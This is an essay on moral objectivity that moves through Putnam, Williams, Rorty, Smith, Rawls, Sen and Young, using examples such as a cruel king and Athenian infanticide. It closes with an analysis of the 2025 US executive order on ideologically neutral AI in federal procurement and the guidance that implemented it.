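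The historian would be partial if she called this king cruel but called her own country's king firm for doing the same thing. To judge the two kings impartially, she has to know what counts as doing the same thing, which requires understanding cruelty. If Putnam is right, she cannot understand cruelty from a standpoint without values.

### Taking "cruel" apart

A philosopher who wants to separate facts from values can say that a historian who calls a king cruel is both stating that he caused a great deal of suffering, which anyone could check, and expressing her disapproval. R. M. Hare seems to have favoured this analysis of "cruel". He pointed out that we can say a man suffered deeply at someone's hands and add that there was nothing wrong in it.

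Putnam replies that "causing deep suffering" doesn't pick out the same acts as "cruel". Before surgeons had anaesthetics, their operations caused terrible pain, but the surgeons were not normally cruel. It could also be extremely cruel for a man to corrupt a gifted young woman to stop her from fulfilling her talent, even if she never felt any obvious pain.

The separatist could try a narrower description, such as "causing pain for fun", which is roughly how J. L. Mackie described cruelty. But the king wanted to frighten other rebels, not to amuse himself. Putnam, following the philosophers Iris Murdoch and John McDowell, thinks no such description will work. In *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World*, Putnam (1992) imagines an outsider who has studied how we use the word "cruel" without sharing our concerns, even in imagination. She could predict that we would call torture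 cruel, but she would be baffled when we called an apparent kindness a subtle form of cruelty, or said that an apparently cruel act was not cruel in the circumstances.

This is a convincing account of how people learn to use the word. It doesn't prove that a neutral description is impossible, because the right one might be very long, or English might have no word for it. We can treat the argument as a challenge to anyone who thinks the historian's sentence has a purely factual part to say what that part is. If the best they can offer is "caused more suffering than was justified", they have put an evaluation back into the description. But they can still claim that "justified" only expresses an attitude. Entanglement would then make the description of the king less factual than it looked, without making the criticism of him more objective. Putnam needs a further argument to rule this out.

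Hare treated "rude" differently, as a plain description. In a story he borrowed, a schoolboy hits a classmate for spitting in his face. When the teacher calls this rude, the boy agrees, apparently without thinking he did anything wrong. Putnam answers that the boy may think rudeness counts against an act but that his classmate deserved it. People have reason to point out that it is sometimes right to be rude, but not that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant. Putnam also quotes the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson against Hare's assumption that a sincere value judgement must move the person who makes it. People who are bored or in despair can fail to want what they judge to be good. By her fortieth chapter, our historian may feel nothing about the prisoners and still mean it when she calls the king cruel.

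### Simplicity in physics

Much of the confidence that values are not factual came from the logical positivists, philosophers who held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by definition or can be tested by experience. "Murder is wrong" seemed to them neither true by definition nor testable. Putnam, in *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, points out that Newton's theory of gravity would not meet this standard either, because it implies no testable prediction until physicists add further assumptions. Scientists test theories as wholes, so a moral statement isn't meaningless merely because no single observation would confirm it.

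Putnam also argues that scientists rely on values when they choose between theories. In *Beyond the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (1982), he says that physicists chose Einstein's theory of gravitation over Alfred North Whitehead's because it seemed simpler, fifty years before anyone thought of an experiment to decide between them. Someone who calls a theory simple and coherent is normally praising it and implying that others ought to accept it. People disagree about what is simple, as they do about what is just, and their views on both have changed over time. The positivist Rudolf Carnap spent much of his later career trying to replace such judgements with an algorithm, and failed.

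So if vagueness and disagreement showed that moral values were merely subjective, they would also show that physicists had no objective reason to prefer Einstein's theory, a conclusion that few people who call morality subjective would accept.

They can reply that simplicity and coherence help us to describe the world correctly, as our successful predictions show, and that moral values do not. Putnam agrees that the two sorts of value serve different concerns. But he argues that to find out whether simpler theories are true more often, we have to rely on simplicity and coherence again, for instance when we decide which records of past experiments to trust. He admits that this justification is circular and thinks it is good enough for most of us.

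Even so, physicists did eventually think of an experiment to decide between Einstein and Whitehead, whereas nobody could design one to decide between the historian and a courtier who admires the king. A person could therefore accept that science depends on values and still doubt that moral judgements can be correct. Putnam has shown that it is a mistake to doubt this just because moral judgements involve values and nobody can reduce them to a formula, but he has not yet given a reason to believe any particular moral judgement.

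Putnam adds that objectivity doesn't require describing anything. In his view, a mathematical statement can be correct even if it doesn't describe any special mathematical objects. If so, "the king was wrong to do it" could be correct even if the strange properties Mackie objected to don't exist. However, moral philosophers can seldom prove their claims the way mathematicians can.

### Internal realism and what Putnam kept

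Putnam also had to explain what it is for a judgement to be true if truth isn't a match with a God's-eye description of the world. Philosophers he called metaphysical realists thought that truth was correspondence with a fixed set of objects, and that the world therefore had a single true and complete description. Putnam objected that nobody could occupy a position from which to compare our thoughts with the world as it is apart from them (Macarthur 2018, *The Many Faces of Objectivity*).

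He also denied that the world determines what counts as an object. A stone, for example, is made up of a collection of particles. It seems that the stone could have contained slightly different particles, but the collection could not. Some philosophers therefore say that the stone and the collection are different things. Others say they are the same thing and explain "could have" in another way. Putnam thought that this was a choice between ways of speaking, and that no fact about the stone requires us to choose one over the other.

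In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), he proposed a view that he called internal realism. Macarthur states its account of truth roughly as follows:

*A statement is true if and only if people would be justified in believing it under good enough conditions for finding out.*

On this account, the king was cruel if people who knew enough about his conduct and were well placed to judge it would be justified in thinking so. The courtiers could all be mistaken, perhaps because none had ever met the prisoners. But good conditions for judging cruelty presumably include being sensitive to other people's pain. The king's admirer may complain that this requirement decides the matter against him in advance, and the definition doesn't give the historian a neutral way to answer him.

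Putnam later gave up the definition for a different reason. A statement can be true, he argued, even if nobody could ever be justified in believing it. Suppose that, by chance, there is no intelligent life elsewhere in the universe. It would then be true that we are alone, but nobody could verify it, because signals from some regions can never reach us. Macarthur shows that by 1995 Putnam held only that, for most everyday statements, truth coincides with justification under good conditions.

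He continued to think that they coincide in ethics. In Macarthur's example, the ancient Greeks could be blind to the injustice of slavery, but unlike a planet beyond the reach of our signals, that injustice could have been discovered by someone thinking about the slaves. This view of moral error is attractive because it allows a whole society to be wrong without anyone having to leave the human point of view to correct it.

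Putnam also continued to reject the idea of a single privileged description. In *Ethics without Ontology* (2004), he defended "pragmatic pluralism", the view that people need many kinds of language, with different standards, and that no one kind could describe all of reality. According to Ben-Menahem's *Putnam, Hilary (1926–2016)* (2017), Putnam argued in the same book that value judgements are objective and open to rational argument, but that accepting this doesn't commit us to a special realm of values.

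### Williams on the world as it is anyway

Bernard Williams, who had defended George's integrity against the utilitarians, agreed with Putnam about thick concepts. He accepted that "the king was cruel" could be true and that people could know it. But he thought science could aim at something ethics could not.

Williams called this an absolute conception of the world, meaning a description that depends as little as possible on the perspective of whoever gives it. Investigators on another planet might have different eyes and no use for the word "green", but they could still arrive at the same physics. If they did, the best explanation might be that physics describes how things are, whatever anyone's perspective. Williams thought we could never correctly explain moral agreement this way, even if everyone came to agree. He also considered moral concepts more fragile than colour concepts, because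 all human beings share the interests that colour words serve, while the interests behind thick concepts differ between communities and may conflict. When people realise how local their moral concepts are, they may lose confidence in using them.

Putnam objects that there is no good evidence that science will converge on one picture of the world. Newton's equations still give approximately correct answers about gravity, but physicists have replaced his picture of what gravity is and may replace Einstein's too. The objection partly misses the point, because Williams had said that his distinction depends on what would explain scientists' agreement if they converged, not on whether they will.

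The better objection is about the word "converge". Two groups of investigators converge if they come to believe the same thing, so someone has to be able to say what each group believes. Yet Williams doubted that there are fully determinate facts about what people's thoughts mean, and he didn't expect physics to supply them. Putnam concludes that whether the aliens agree with us would depend on how we interpret them, which would make the absolute conception absolute only from our perspective.

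Williams replied in a lecture, *Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline* (2000). He said he had never regarded physics as the ultimate metaphysical truth, or thought that anyone could describe the world without concepts. He took it as obvious that nobody could reduce meaning to physics. He also argued that an absolute description would not be better for most purposes, because we need concepts rooted in our own history and culture to understand ourselves.

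In *Reply to Bernard Williams’ ‘Philosophy as a Humanistic Discipline’*, Putnam (2001) said that he had never accused Williams of wanting to describe the world without concepts. He had assumed that Williams meant the absolute description to cover the *whole* world, including the people who talk about it, and he would go on assuming this until Williams corrected him. Such a description would have to include the fact that the words "the earth" refer to a particular planet. Putnam thinks that this fact is as objective as the planet's distance from the sun, but the language of physics cannot express it.

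Williams could avoid the problem by giving up the assumption of completeness. An absolute description of the galaxies need not mention historians or what they mean. He could then still say that aliens might share our physics without sharing our idea of cruelty. Putnam more or less agrees, and grants that there could be creatures to whom our ethics would not apply and who could not even understand it. But he denies that our moral judgements are therefore true only in the social world of those who need them. He seems to be right. Creatures without bodies might have no use for the concept of cruelty, but that would not excuse what the king did to people.

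### Dewey on particular problems

Putnam found an alternative to the absolute conception in the work of the American pragmatist John Dewey. Dewey thought people begin to inquire when they face a "problematical situation", a particular difficulty they don't know how to resolve. They suggest a remedy, listen to objections, then try the remedy and see what happens. They may then have to change the remedy or what they want from it. Putnam explains in *A Reconsideration of Deweyan Democracy* (1992) that Dewey took it for granted that some resolutions are better than others, and saw no need to prove first that the universe contains facts about what is better.

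Suppose the king's son inherits the rebellious province and wants peace. His advisers recommend cutting off more hands. He could instead ask people there why they rebelled, and lower the taxes in one district to see whether it became calmer. He might learn that his father's punishments had kept people quiet for a year and then made them desperate. He might also realise that he had been calling the province peaceful when people were only too frightened to complain. He would start from the concerns of a medieval king, but he could still find out that some of his beliefs were false and some of his aims were bad.

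The son would be unlikely to learn any of this from his courtiers. Dewey thought privilege narrows people's outlook, and that any class of experts will drift from the interests of those it is supposed to serve. Putnam reads this as part of Dewey's case for democracy. People can't apply their intelligence fully to social problems unless information flows freely and everybody can criticise others' proposals.

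In *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, Putnam says that we can give up perspective-independent answers and still have objective resolutions to problems that are "situated", meaning they arise in a particular place and time. He calls this "objectivity enough". We can label the view situated objectivity, although in that paper he uses "situated" to describe the problems. He thinks someone who defends free speech does so from within a tradition. She tries to learn which parts of that tradition she could recommend to other people, and where it falls short of what they have to offer.

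Dewey's method works best when people can try something and then change course. Putnam admits that it gives little help to the young Frenchman in Jean-Paul Sartre's example, who must either join the Resistance or stay with his ageing mother. The young man can't try both, and he wants to do what is right rather than what will produce the most good.

The same difficulty can affect public decisions. Suppose the son experimented by maiming prisoners in one district, and this kept the peace. He would have learned something about deterrence, but we would not conclude that the punishment was acceptable. A follower of Dewey can rightly say that the son should also ask whether peace is worth having on those terms, and whether he may use prisoners for such a purpose at all. But the son can't answer those questions by waiting to see what happens.

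### Rorty and agreement within a community

Richard Rorty, another American pragmatist, thought that philosophers could do without the traditional idea of objectivity. According to Macarthur, Rorty sometimes said that he had abandoned it and sometimes that he had reduced it to solidarity. On this view, Putnam has described only agreement within a community. The historian and her readers agree that the king was cruel because they grew up in a society that abhors mutilation, and when they call this opinion objective, they are praising it.

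Putnam considers the suggestion that "justified" can only mean justified by the standards of some culture. He replies that there must then be a plain fact about what those standards are and whether a belief meets them. If this too depended on a culture's standards, nobody could tell being right from thinking they are right. He adds that it is very hard to say where one culture stops and another begins. The court, the rebellious province and the monasteries might all have different standards.

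This shows that Rorty can't make *everything* relative to a culture. But he could accept ordinary facts about what communities believe and say that only moral justification is relative to a culture. The case of a dissenter seems more telling. Suppose one monk is the only person in the kingdom who thinks it cruel to cut off prisoners' hands. If cruelty were a matter of agreement, he would be wrong now but become right once he had persuaded enough people, even though the punishment hadn't changed.

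Rorty might answer that the monk appeals to what a better version of his community would think. The courtiers could say the same about their own view, so someone has to explain what would make the community better. Putnam can say that the members of a better community would have heard from the prisoners and could criticise the king without losing their own hands. Dewey thought inquiry needed these conditions.

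If Rorty said that we value those conditions only because we grew up in a liberal society, Putnam would accept part of the point. Putnam says that a judgement can claim to be objectively valid even though a particular culture shaped it, and that this is as true in science as in ethics. As Nagel pointed out, people learn geometry from their society too. Putnam has no metaphysical explanation of how he knows that freedom of speech is better than the alternatives. He can only give the reasons that other people with liberal convictions give, which won't satisfy anyone who wants a proof. Putnam also thought that Rorty misunderstood the pragmatist tradition. In *The Story of Pragmatism* (2011), he denied that William James or Dewey had been a "Rortian relativist".

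### Chaste women and kingly punishments

Agreement helps even less when two communities don't share a thick concept. Putnam discusses traditional communities that regard a woman as unchaste if she is alone in a closed room with a man who is not her husband or father. Williams held that members of such a community could know that she was unchaste, but that outsiders who didn't share its values could not use the word as its members did. He also thought that when two ways of life are so far apart that neither group could really adopt the other's, the question of which is right does not arise.

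Putnam calls this a contradiction, because Williams says both that the community's judgement is true and that outsiders cannot appraise it as true or false. Putnam observes that most of us would not call the woman unchaste for having been alone in an office with her employer. Even those of us who value chastity would deny that she had done anything unchaste. So Williams cannot easily avoid the contradiction by letting outsiders agree that she was unchaste and add that chastity is not a virtue. A defender of Williams could reply that the two groups have different concepts and only appear to contradict each other, but the groups would still disagree about whether her neighbours may shame her for being alone with him.

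Suppose the king's court uses the word "kingly" to praise a ruler for making his enemies afraid. Its members call the punishment of the prisoners kingly, but the historian calls it cruel. Putnam thinks she can sensibly ask whether a particular practice was wrong, but that asking whether the court's whole way of life was wrong would be as silly as asking this about our own. His example is Aztec human sacrifice. Williams allows us to say that the Aztecs were mistaken in believing that their gods would be angry without it. Putnam asks why we can't also say that the practice based on this belief was wrong.

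The false belief cannot be the whole explanation, since killing people to please a god might be wrong even if the god existed. But the Aztecs would have had much less reason to continue if they had known that there was no angry god. In the same way, the historian can ask the courtiers whether fear really prevents rebellions and what became of the men who lost their hands. She may also learn from them, just as Putnam thinks an atheist can admire the solidarity of the Amish, a traditional Christian community, without adopting their religion. Perhaps the courtiers expected a kingly ruler to keep his promises to towns that surrendered, whereas kings in her own country often broke such promises.

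Criticising a practice doesn't entitle outsiders to abolish it by force. Dewey thought that even benevolent despots generally fail to do people good, because they give those people no say in what the good is. But Putnam rejects the view of the economist Stephen Marglin and the anthropologist Frédérique Marglin that outsiders can't criticise practices such as female circumcision in traditional societies. He thinks the real paternalists are those who would keep women from hearing about alternatives on the grounds that the women are already satisfied. On this view, showing Sunita the death rates for girls wouldn't wrong her, whatever she then decided.

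Putnam also doubts that people who disagree about values usually agree about the facts, and asks when a Nazi and an anti-Nazi ever did. He is right that opponents normally have plenty of facts left to argue about, but they might still disagree after settling them. A courtier could visit the maimed prisoners, admit that the punishment had caused the second rebellion, and still say that the king's honour required it. Following the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams, Putnam claims only that people can always discuss a dispute further, not that such a man must give way.

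The historian could ask the courtier whether he would think the same if he had been one of the prisoners. The courtier might sincerely say yes, because he and everyone whose opinion he respects have heard the punishment called kingly since childhood. A foreign merchant who passed the prisoners on the road might see much more easily what was wrong, but the court would have to be willing to listen to him.

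## Infanticide in ancient Athens: whose judgement must be heard

Custom can hide worse cruelties than maiming prisoners. Adam Smith, in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), points out that almost every state in ancient Greece, including Athens, let parents abandon newborn babies to hunger or wild animals. Smith thought a baby's helplessness would make even a furious enemy spare it, yet nobody blamed Athenian parents who left a baby to die because bringing it up was inconvenient.

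Smith was prepared to excuse very poor people, who often could not feed both themselves and a child. He compared them to someone running from an enemy who drops a baby because trying to save it would only get them both killed. He guessed that the Greeks had started exposing babies in conditions like these and continued out of habit after they grew richer. Philosophers did no better. By Smith's account, Aristotle thought magistrates should often encourage the practice, and Plato, for all his love of mankind, never condemned it.

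A father who abandoned his infant daughter to die could have been impartial in Hooker's sense, because he might have applied the city's custom to his own family as he would to anyone else's. To see what was wrong, he would have had to question the custom. Smith thought people could do this by imagining how an impartial spectator would judge it, while Rawls would have considered it from behind a veil of ignorance. Sen argued that Smith's method is better at catching a mistake that everyone around us shares.

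### Smith's impartial spectator

For Smith, moral judgement begins with sympathy, by which he meant sharing any of another person's feelings, not only sorrow. We can't directly feel what someone else feels, so we imagine being in his situation. If we would feel much as he does, we approve of his feeling. For example, a man shouts at a waiter because his soup is cold. The woman at the next table imagines being served cold soup, feels only mild annoyance, and concludes that he is overreacting.

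Real onlookers have their own interests and favourites, and people are worst at judging themselves. So Smith says we should examine our conduct as we imagine a fair and impartial spectator would. This spectator resembles an ordinary person with no stake in the matter, and has emotions and limited knowledge. Smith thought we could properly compare our own interests with other people's only by consulting this "judge within".

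The spectator can disagree with the neighbours. Smith distinguished the standard of exact propriety, as far as we can grasp it, from the standard that most people reach, and thought a wise man would judge himself mainly by the first. Sympathy also depends more on a person's situation than on the feelings he displays, so a spectator can sympathise with somebody who doesn't understand his own situation, such as a baby left on a hillside. An Athenian who imagined himself in the baby's place might have thought less about his own inconvenience.

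Smith was fairly confident that people could recover from a bad custom. He believed moral feelings rest on the strongest passions in human nature, so custom can warp them but not entirely pervert them. Custom does the most damage to judgements about particular practices. He says no society could last a moment if people generally behaved as those Greek parents did.

### What the veil of ignorance hides

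Rawls replaced the single onlooker with an imaginary agreement. In his original position, parties who represent the citizens of one society choose principles for its main institutions. A veil of ignorance hides their wealth, social class, talents and values from them, but they still know general facts about economics and psychology and that they all belong to the same society. Because no party can favour his own position without knowing what it is, Rawls thought they would agree on equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and would allow economic inequalities only if these most benefited the worst off. Harsanyi's impartial observer would maximise average utility instead.

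The veil would help Athenian babies only if the parties represented them. If the parties knew they would all be adult citizens, they might make the rules on exposure fair between rich and poor fathers, but none of them would fear being exposed. If any of them could turn out to be a newborn girl whose father didn't want her, they would almost certainly forbid the practice. They are equally ignorant of their own positions in both versions, and only the group G has changed. Rawls would have included the newborn, since he thought infants have basic rights, but an Athenian designing the procedure might not have thought to.

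### Sen's three charges

Sen learned a great deal from Rawls, with whom he taught a course on social justice in the late 1960s. Gilardone (2011), in *Rawls’ influence and counter-influence on Sen*, traces how he gradually came to reject Rawls's original position. Sen's main complaint was that it models closed impartiality, in which only a group's members judge what the group does. Under open impartiality, the members also consult outsiders and must take their views seriously, but need not give them a vote. Mei reports in *Are Reasons Enough?* that Sen finds three faults in closed impartiality, which he calls exclusionary neglect, inclusionary incoherence and procedural parochialism.

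Exclusionary neglect means ignoring people whom a decision affects because they don't belong to the group making it. In 427 BC, the Athenian assembly voted to kill every adult man in Mytilene, a city that had tried to leave the Athenian alliance, and reversed the decision the next day. If the Athenians had decided behind a veil of ignorance but known they would all be Athenians, they could have been perfectly fair to one another and still killed the Mytileneans.

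Inclusionary incoherence arises when a decision changes who belongs to the group. Suppose an island with 1,000 adults must choose whether to limit the size of families. Without a limit, they will have 1,000 children. With one, they will have 600, who will each have more land. If the parties behind the veil are to represent everyone who will live on the island, there should be 2,000 of them without the limit and 1,600 with it. The islanders therefore can't say who the parties are until they have made the decision the parties were supposed to make. The limit would also change when couples conceive, so many of the 600 children would not be among the 1,000. In *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, Riley connects this charge with a problem Parfit raised about choices that affect which people will exist.

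The islanders could let only the existing adults choose, but this leaves out the people who will live with the result longest. They could instead include every child who might be born under either policy. A party would then have to consider that she might never exist and decide whether that would be bad for her.

A Rawlsian can reply that the parties choose general principles, not population policies, and that equal liberty is a good principle for 1,600 people or 2,000. This deals with much of the problem, but not with questions such as how much land each generation should leave to the next, because the answer depends partly on how many people there will be. Sen's approach avoids the contradiction more easily. People from the mainland can judge the island's policy because open impartiality doesn't require the judges to be the same people as those affected. But being outsiders doesn't help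 them decide whether it is better to have 600 children with plenty of land or 1,000 with less.

Athenian infanticide illustrates procedural parochialism, in which the members of a group can set aside their private interests but keep a prejudice they all share. A veil of ignorance could make an Athenian forget that he has an unwanted daughter, but he would still believe that decent people expose babies if he thought of this as common knowledge rather than his own opinion. According to a review in openDemocracy, Sen accepts that the veil helps remove vested interests but denies that it ensures open scrutiny of people's values. He thought that people at a distance could help scrutinise practices as different as the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban, the selective abortion of female foetuses in parts of Asia, and capital punishment in the United States.

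### Why Rawls stopped at the border

In *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, Valentini (2010) argues that Sen has misunderstood why Rawls consulted only fellow citizens. On her reading, Rawls thinks that demanding principles of justice apply only among people who stand in certain relations. Some of his followers think the relation that matters is coercion, because a state that taxes its citizens and locks them up if they disobey must justify its institutions to them in a way it need not do for foreigners. Others emphasise that citizens cooperate to produce the goods they share. Valentini says that if the relevant relations existed worldwide, it would be arbitrary to leave anyone out.

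This explains well why the original position has members at all. It gives the Athenians no excuse over Mytilene, since they had besieged the city to keep it in their alliance and could hardly deny that they were coercing its people. It also leaves room for other duties, such as a duty not to massacre foreigners one has never ruled. But the reply addresses only the question of whom a state owes a justification. The charge of parochialism is about people who might notice that the justification is bad, as a passing merchant might even if Athens owed him nothing.

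Benjamin Elmore, in the journal Theoria, defends Rawls against that charge too. He argues that we should judge the original position as part of a larger theory that also includes public reason and reflective equilibrium. In reflective equilibrium, a person compares her principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises either until they fit. In the narrow version, an Athenian might adjust his views a little and end up with a consistent defence of infanticide. In the wide version, he must also consider rival moral views and the arguments for them, including the views of foreigners who raise all their children. If he found these arguments convincing, he could change his principles or redesign the original position.

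Rawls's theory as a whole therefore seems less closed than Sen suggests, though the original position is closed on its own. Wide reflective equilibrium allows people to learn from outsiders, but someone could easily believe they had reached it after reading only authors they already liked. Sen would make them look beyond those authors. A Rawlsian can accept this without giving up the original position, which would still be useful for deciding what citizens may force one another to do.

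Sen also has to say which outsiders to believe. If almost all the Greek states allowed infanticide, an Athenian who asked in neighbouring cities would mostly have heard that it was normal. Counting foreign opinions would have made him more confident of his mistake, so he would have had to combine them critically, as Sen's trans-positional objectivity requires. Valentini raises the same problem with societies that regard women as inferior to men. She thinks that if public reasoning gives such views full weight, it will contain views that nobody can reconcile, and that if it excludes them, it already presupposes that people are morally equal and is not much more open than Rawls's. She also asks why anyone would want to hear from everybody unless they already believed in equality.

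Another reason to listen is that we may be wrong. An astronomer reads a rival's paper in case he has found an error in her work, whether or not she considers him an equal. The Athenians could have listened to a visitor who despised all Greeks but asked an awkward question about infanticide. We can also let someone join a discussion without giving weight to whatever he concludes. Valentini is right, though, that listening alone can't settle anything. Whoever weighs the answers has to rely on some moral convictions, and for most of us these include that a girl's life matters as much as a boy's.

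### Whether the spectator is just another Athenian

Sen used Smith's impartial spectator as an alternative to Rawls, but it isn't obvious that the spectator could have helped the Athenians. Smith himself says that someone who grew up alone could no more judge his own character than the beauty of his own face, because other people are the mirror in which we first see ourselves. Critics infer that the impartial spectator is made up of the reactions we have learned to expect from those around us. An Athenian who asked what a fair-minded onlooker would think of exposing a baby would have imagined a fair-minded Athenian, who would have seen nothing wrong with it.

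A slave in Virginia before the American Civil War would have had the same difficulty. Suppose he refuses to work and his owner punishes him. A neighbour with no slaves and nothing to gain might sincerely judge the slave to be in the wrong, because the neighbour takes slavery for granted and considers only whether the order was reasonable.

Sagar (2025), in *Adam Smith, David Hume, and the Problem of Moral Relativism*, thinks scholars have unduly neglected Smith's discussion of custom. That discussion contains evidence for both sides. The passage on infanticide seems to support the critics, since custom misled even thinkers as reflective as Aristotle and Plato. But a few pages earlier, Smith says that Africans have a magnanimity their "sordid" masters can scarcely conceive of, and calls it a cruelty of fortune that nations of heroes should be slaves to the refuse of Europe's jails. He came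 from a country that profited from the slave trade, so his upbringing evidently did not determine which wrongs he could recognise. It must have influenced him, though, since he calls whole peoples savages in the same pages.

Some of Smith's defenders reply that a spectator can criticise a society by its own standards. An Athenian could have started from the belief, which Smith thought nearly universal, that only the cruellest conqueror kills infants, and asked why a father may do what would disgrace an enemy soldier. This argument is powerful and needs no standards from outside Athens. But it shows only that the two beliefs are hard to reconcile. The father could reply that the soldier kills someone else's child, while he disposes of his own. To answer him, a critic would have to show that children don't belong to their fathers in that way, and Athenian tradition might not have helped much.

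The political theorist Fonna Forman-Barzilai suggests that Smith found the extra help in religion. He calls the spectator a "demigod", partly mortal and partly immortal, and she thinks he meant that God gives the conscience some independence from society. If so, the spectator seems unnecessary, because someone who knew what God thought of exposing babies would not have to imagine what an impartial stranger thought.

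A more modest amendment is to educate the spectator. On this pluralist version of the theory, a person deliberately learns how people in other places and periods have judged things, as well as what her neighbours think, so that the spectator she imagines can draw on several moral outlooks. If her husband expects her to dress up for a wedding, she doesn't need these outlooks, because she doesn't have to ask whether formal clothes are just. But when the justice of a custom is in question, she can use them to compare it with the alternatives.

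Several cultures may make the same mistake, as most of the Greek states did. Defenders of the amendment claim only that comparing outlooks helps a person notice that she has been favouring what is familiar, not that any of the outlooks is correct. For example, Smith describes Europeans who were astonished that some peoples of North America squeezed their children's heads between boards. They failed to reflect, he says, that European ladies had spent nearly a century squeezing their own bodies into an unnatural shape with corsets, though everyone knew that this caused disease. A European who noticed the resemblance would have learned something about corsets without having to approve of the North American practice.

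The amendment improves Smith's theory, but a person who collects moral outlooks on her own still decides which to collect and what they imply. If the Athenian had read about a people who brought up every child, he might have concluded that they were sentimental. Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*, point out that Sen's spectators, unlike Smith's, are real people who take part in public discussion. They are closer to Smith's "man without", an actual observer, than to his imaginary "man within". A real visitor from that people could have told the Athenian that he had misunderstood them.

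He might still have ignored her. Fraser (2012), in *Distant voices*, doubts that Sen's open dialogue can challenge entrenched beliefs, and fears that people will just keep holding them side by side. Bréban and Gilardone reply that Smith can explain why people sometimes change their minds, because sympathy lets an outside observer influence our inner judge. This explanation is plausible for a man who wants the visitor to think well of him, but less so for one who thinks of her as a barbarian.

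### Young on difference

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), the American political theorist Iris Marion Young objected to the ideal of impartiality itself, not only to its closed forms. An impartial reasoner has to set aside the details of his situation, his feelings and his own point of view to reach conclusions that any rational person would accept. Young argued that this denies difference, because it treats whatever distinguishes people as irrelevant to justice. She also thought nobody could do it. In her view, powerful people usually take their own experience to be everybody's and pass off their view as universal, so anyone who disagrees seems to be pleading for a special interest. The powerful may then see no need to consult anyone else, since they believe they have already been impartial on everyone's behalf.

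Athens fits this description rather well. Women could not speak in the assembly, and the father normally decided whether to bring up a child. When Athenian men discussed whether a baby was inconvenient, they were unlikely to ask its mother. A philosopher who then wrote about what was useful to "the city" could overlook its women, who made up half the adults.

Defenders of impartiality reply that Young's charge is itself an appeal to fair treatment. If powerful people do wrong by treating their own experience as everyone's, it is presumably because they give it more weight than it deserves, which is what we normally mean by partiality. A complaint that men have ignored women's experience would have no force against someone who saw nothing wrong with favouring men. In a passage Mei quotes, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes the related point that people who bring a neglected perspective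 into a public debate usually offer it as something everyone ought to accept, not merely as their own.

This reply is correct, but Young could accept most of it. She wanted just decisions but rejected the belief that one person can reach them by setting aside everyone's differences. She can agree that it should not matter whether a rule harms men or women, and still deny that a roomful of men can work out by themselves what women would lose. Friedman had much the same doubt about detachment. Young's critique is therefore much stronger against a solitary spectator than against Sen, who wanted real people to take part.

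Even Sen may expect too much of discussion. Mei argues that Sen relies on people to translate their convictions into reasons that others can share. Following the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, Mei thinks some convictions belong to a whole way of life and lose their meaning when translated, so people may agree on the reasons without understanding one another. For example, an Athenian family welcomed a new baby with a ceremony at the hearth some days after the birth, and the father may have felt that until then the child didn't quite belong to the household. A visitor who heard only that he couldn't afford a dowry would have missed this. She would need to understand it to have much hope of persuading him, though understanding it would give her no reason to think he was right.

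Young's remedy was to give oppressed groups a guaranteed voice, including a veto over policies that directly affect them. Women, for example, could veto policies on reproduction. With such a veto, Athenian mothers might have saved many babies. But some of them would have been desperately poor, or would have grown up with the same custom as their husbands, and might have voted to keep infanticide. The babies could not have told anyone what they stood to lose, so whoever spoke for them would have had to imagine being left on the hillside, roughly as Smith recommended.

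## The US order on ideologically neutral AI

Young suspected that when powerful people call a view impartial, it is usually their own. Executive Order 14319, which US President Donald Trump signed in July 2025, is a good test of this. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells federal agencies to buy large language models only if they are truthful and ideologically neutral. These models, which run services such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language.

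### What agencies may buy

The order sets out two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

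The order binds federal agencies, including the military departments and wholly owned government corporations. It affects companies only through their contracts, and says the government should hesitate to regulate what they sell privately. If a company breaks the terms and does not fix the breach within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the company for removing the model. Part of the neutrality principle is as much about openness as neutrality, since companies can meet its requirement to be open about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

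The White House budget office (OMB) had 120 days to issue guidance and took about three weeks longer. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated 11 December, applies to every new purchase of a language model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, and should add the memo's terms to existing contracts where practical. They must ask each seller for its acceptable use rules, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for more, such as training details and bias test results. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. It does not require the terms for models under free open-source licences. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

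In 2026, other agencies turned this into contract language. In March, the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, published a draft clause that again named DEI as an ideological dogma (Fox Rothschild, *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean*, 2026). The agency dropped that phrase from a revised draft in June and took comments until 3 August (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). On 20 October, the Pentagon issued templates for its own contracts and a reminder that compliance is mandatory (Harper, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, 2026). Under the templates, a contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*).

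### The values in the order

Like the examiner marking history scripts, the order is not neutral about what makes a good answer. It ranks accuracy above making pictures of the past more diverse. Its first example is an AI model that changed the race or sex of Vikings, the Pope and the Founding Fathers when users asked for images, and hardly anyone would defend the results as historically accurate.

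But the order also calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and names no other. Its description of DEI includes incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Researchers use these concepts and debate them with evidence, so including them in an answer is not much like generating a picture of a Viking woman with the wrong ancestry. Suppose an official asks a model why banks turn down black mortgage applicants more often. If there is good evidence that lending rules put these applicants at a disadvantage, truth-seeking requires the model to report it. A developer who had read the order's opening paragraphs might still think it safer for the model to leave that evidence out.

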